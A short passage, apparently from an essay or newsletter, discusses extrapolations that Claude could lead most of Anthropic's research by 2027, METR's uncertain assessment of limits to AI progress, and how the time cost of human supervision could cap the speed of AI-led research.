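Todd's extrapolation, which thezvi quotes, is even faster. If the trend in Anthropic's figures continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic's 26% covers the tasks that AI learned to lead first, and the remaining ones may be harder. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment.

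Human supervision could also limit the speed of research even if AI led all of it. If supervising a task took a fifth as long as doing it, AI could lead all of Anthropic's research and make it only five times as fast. To go faster, Anthropic would have to hire more supervisors or trust AI to work with less supervision.
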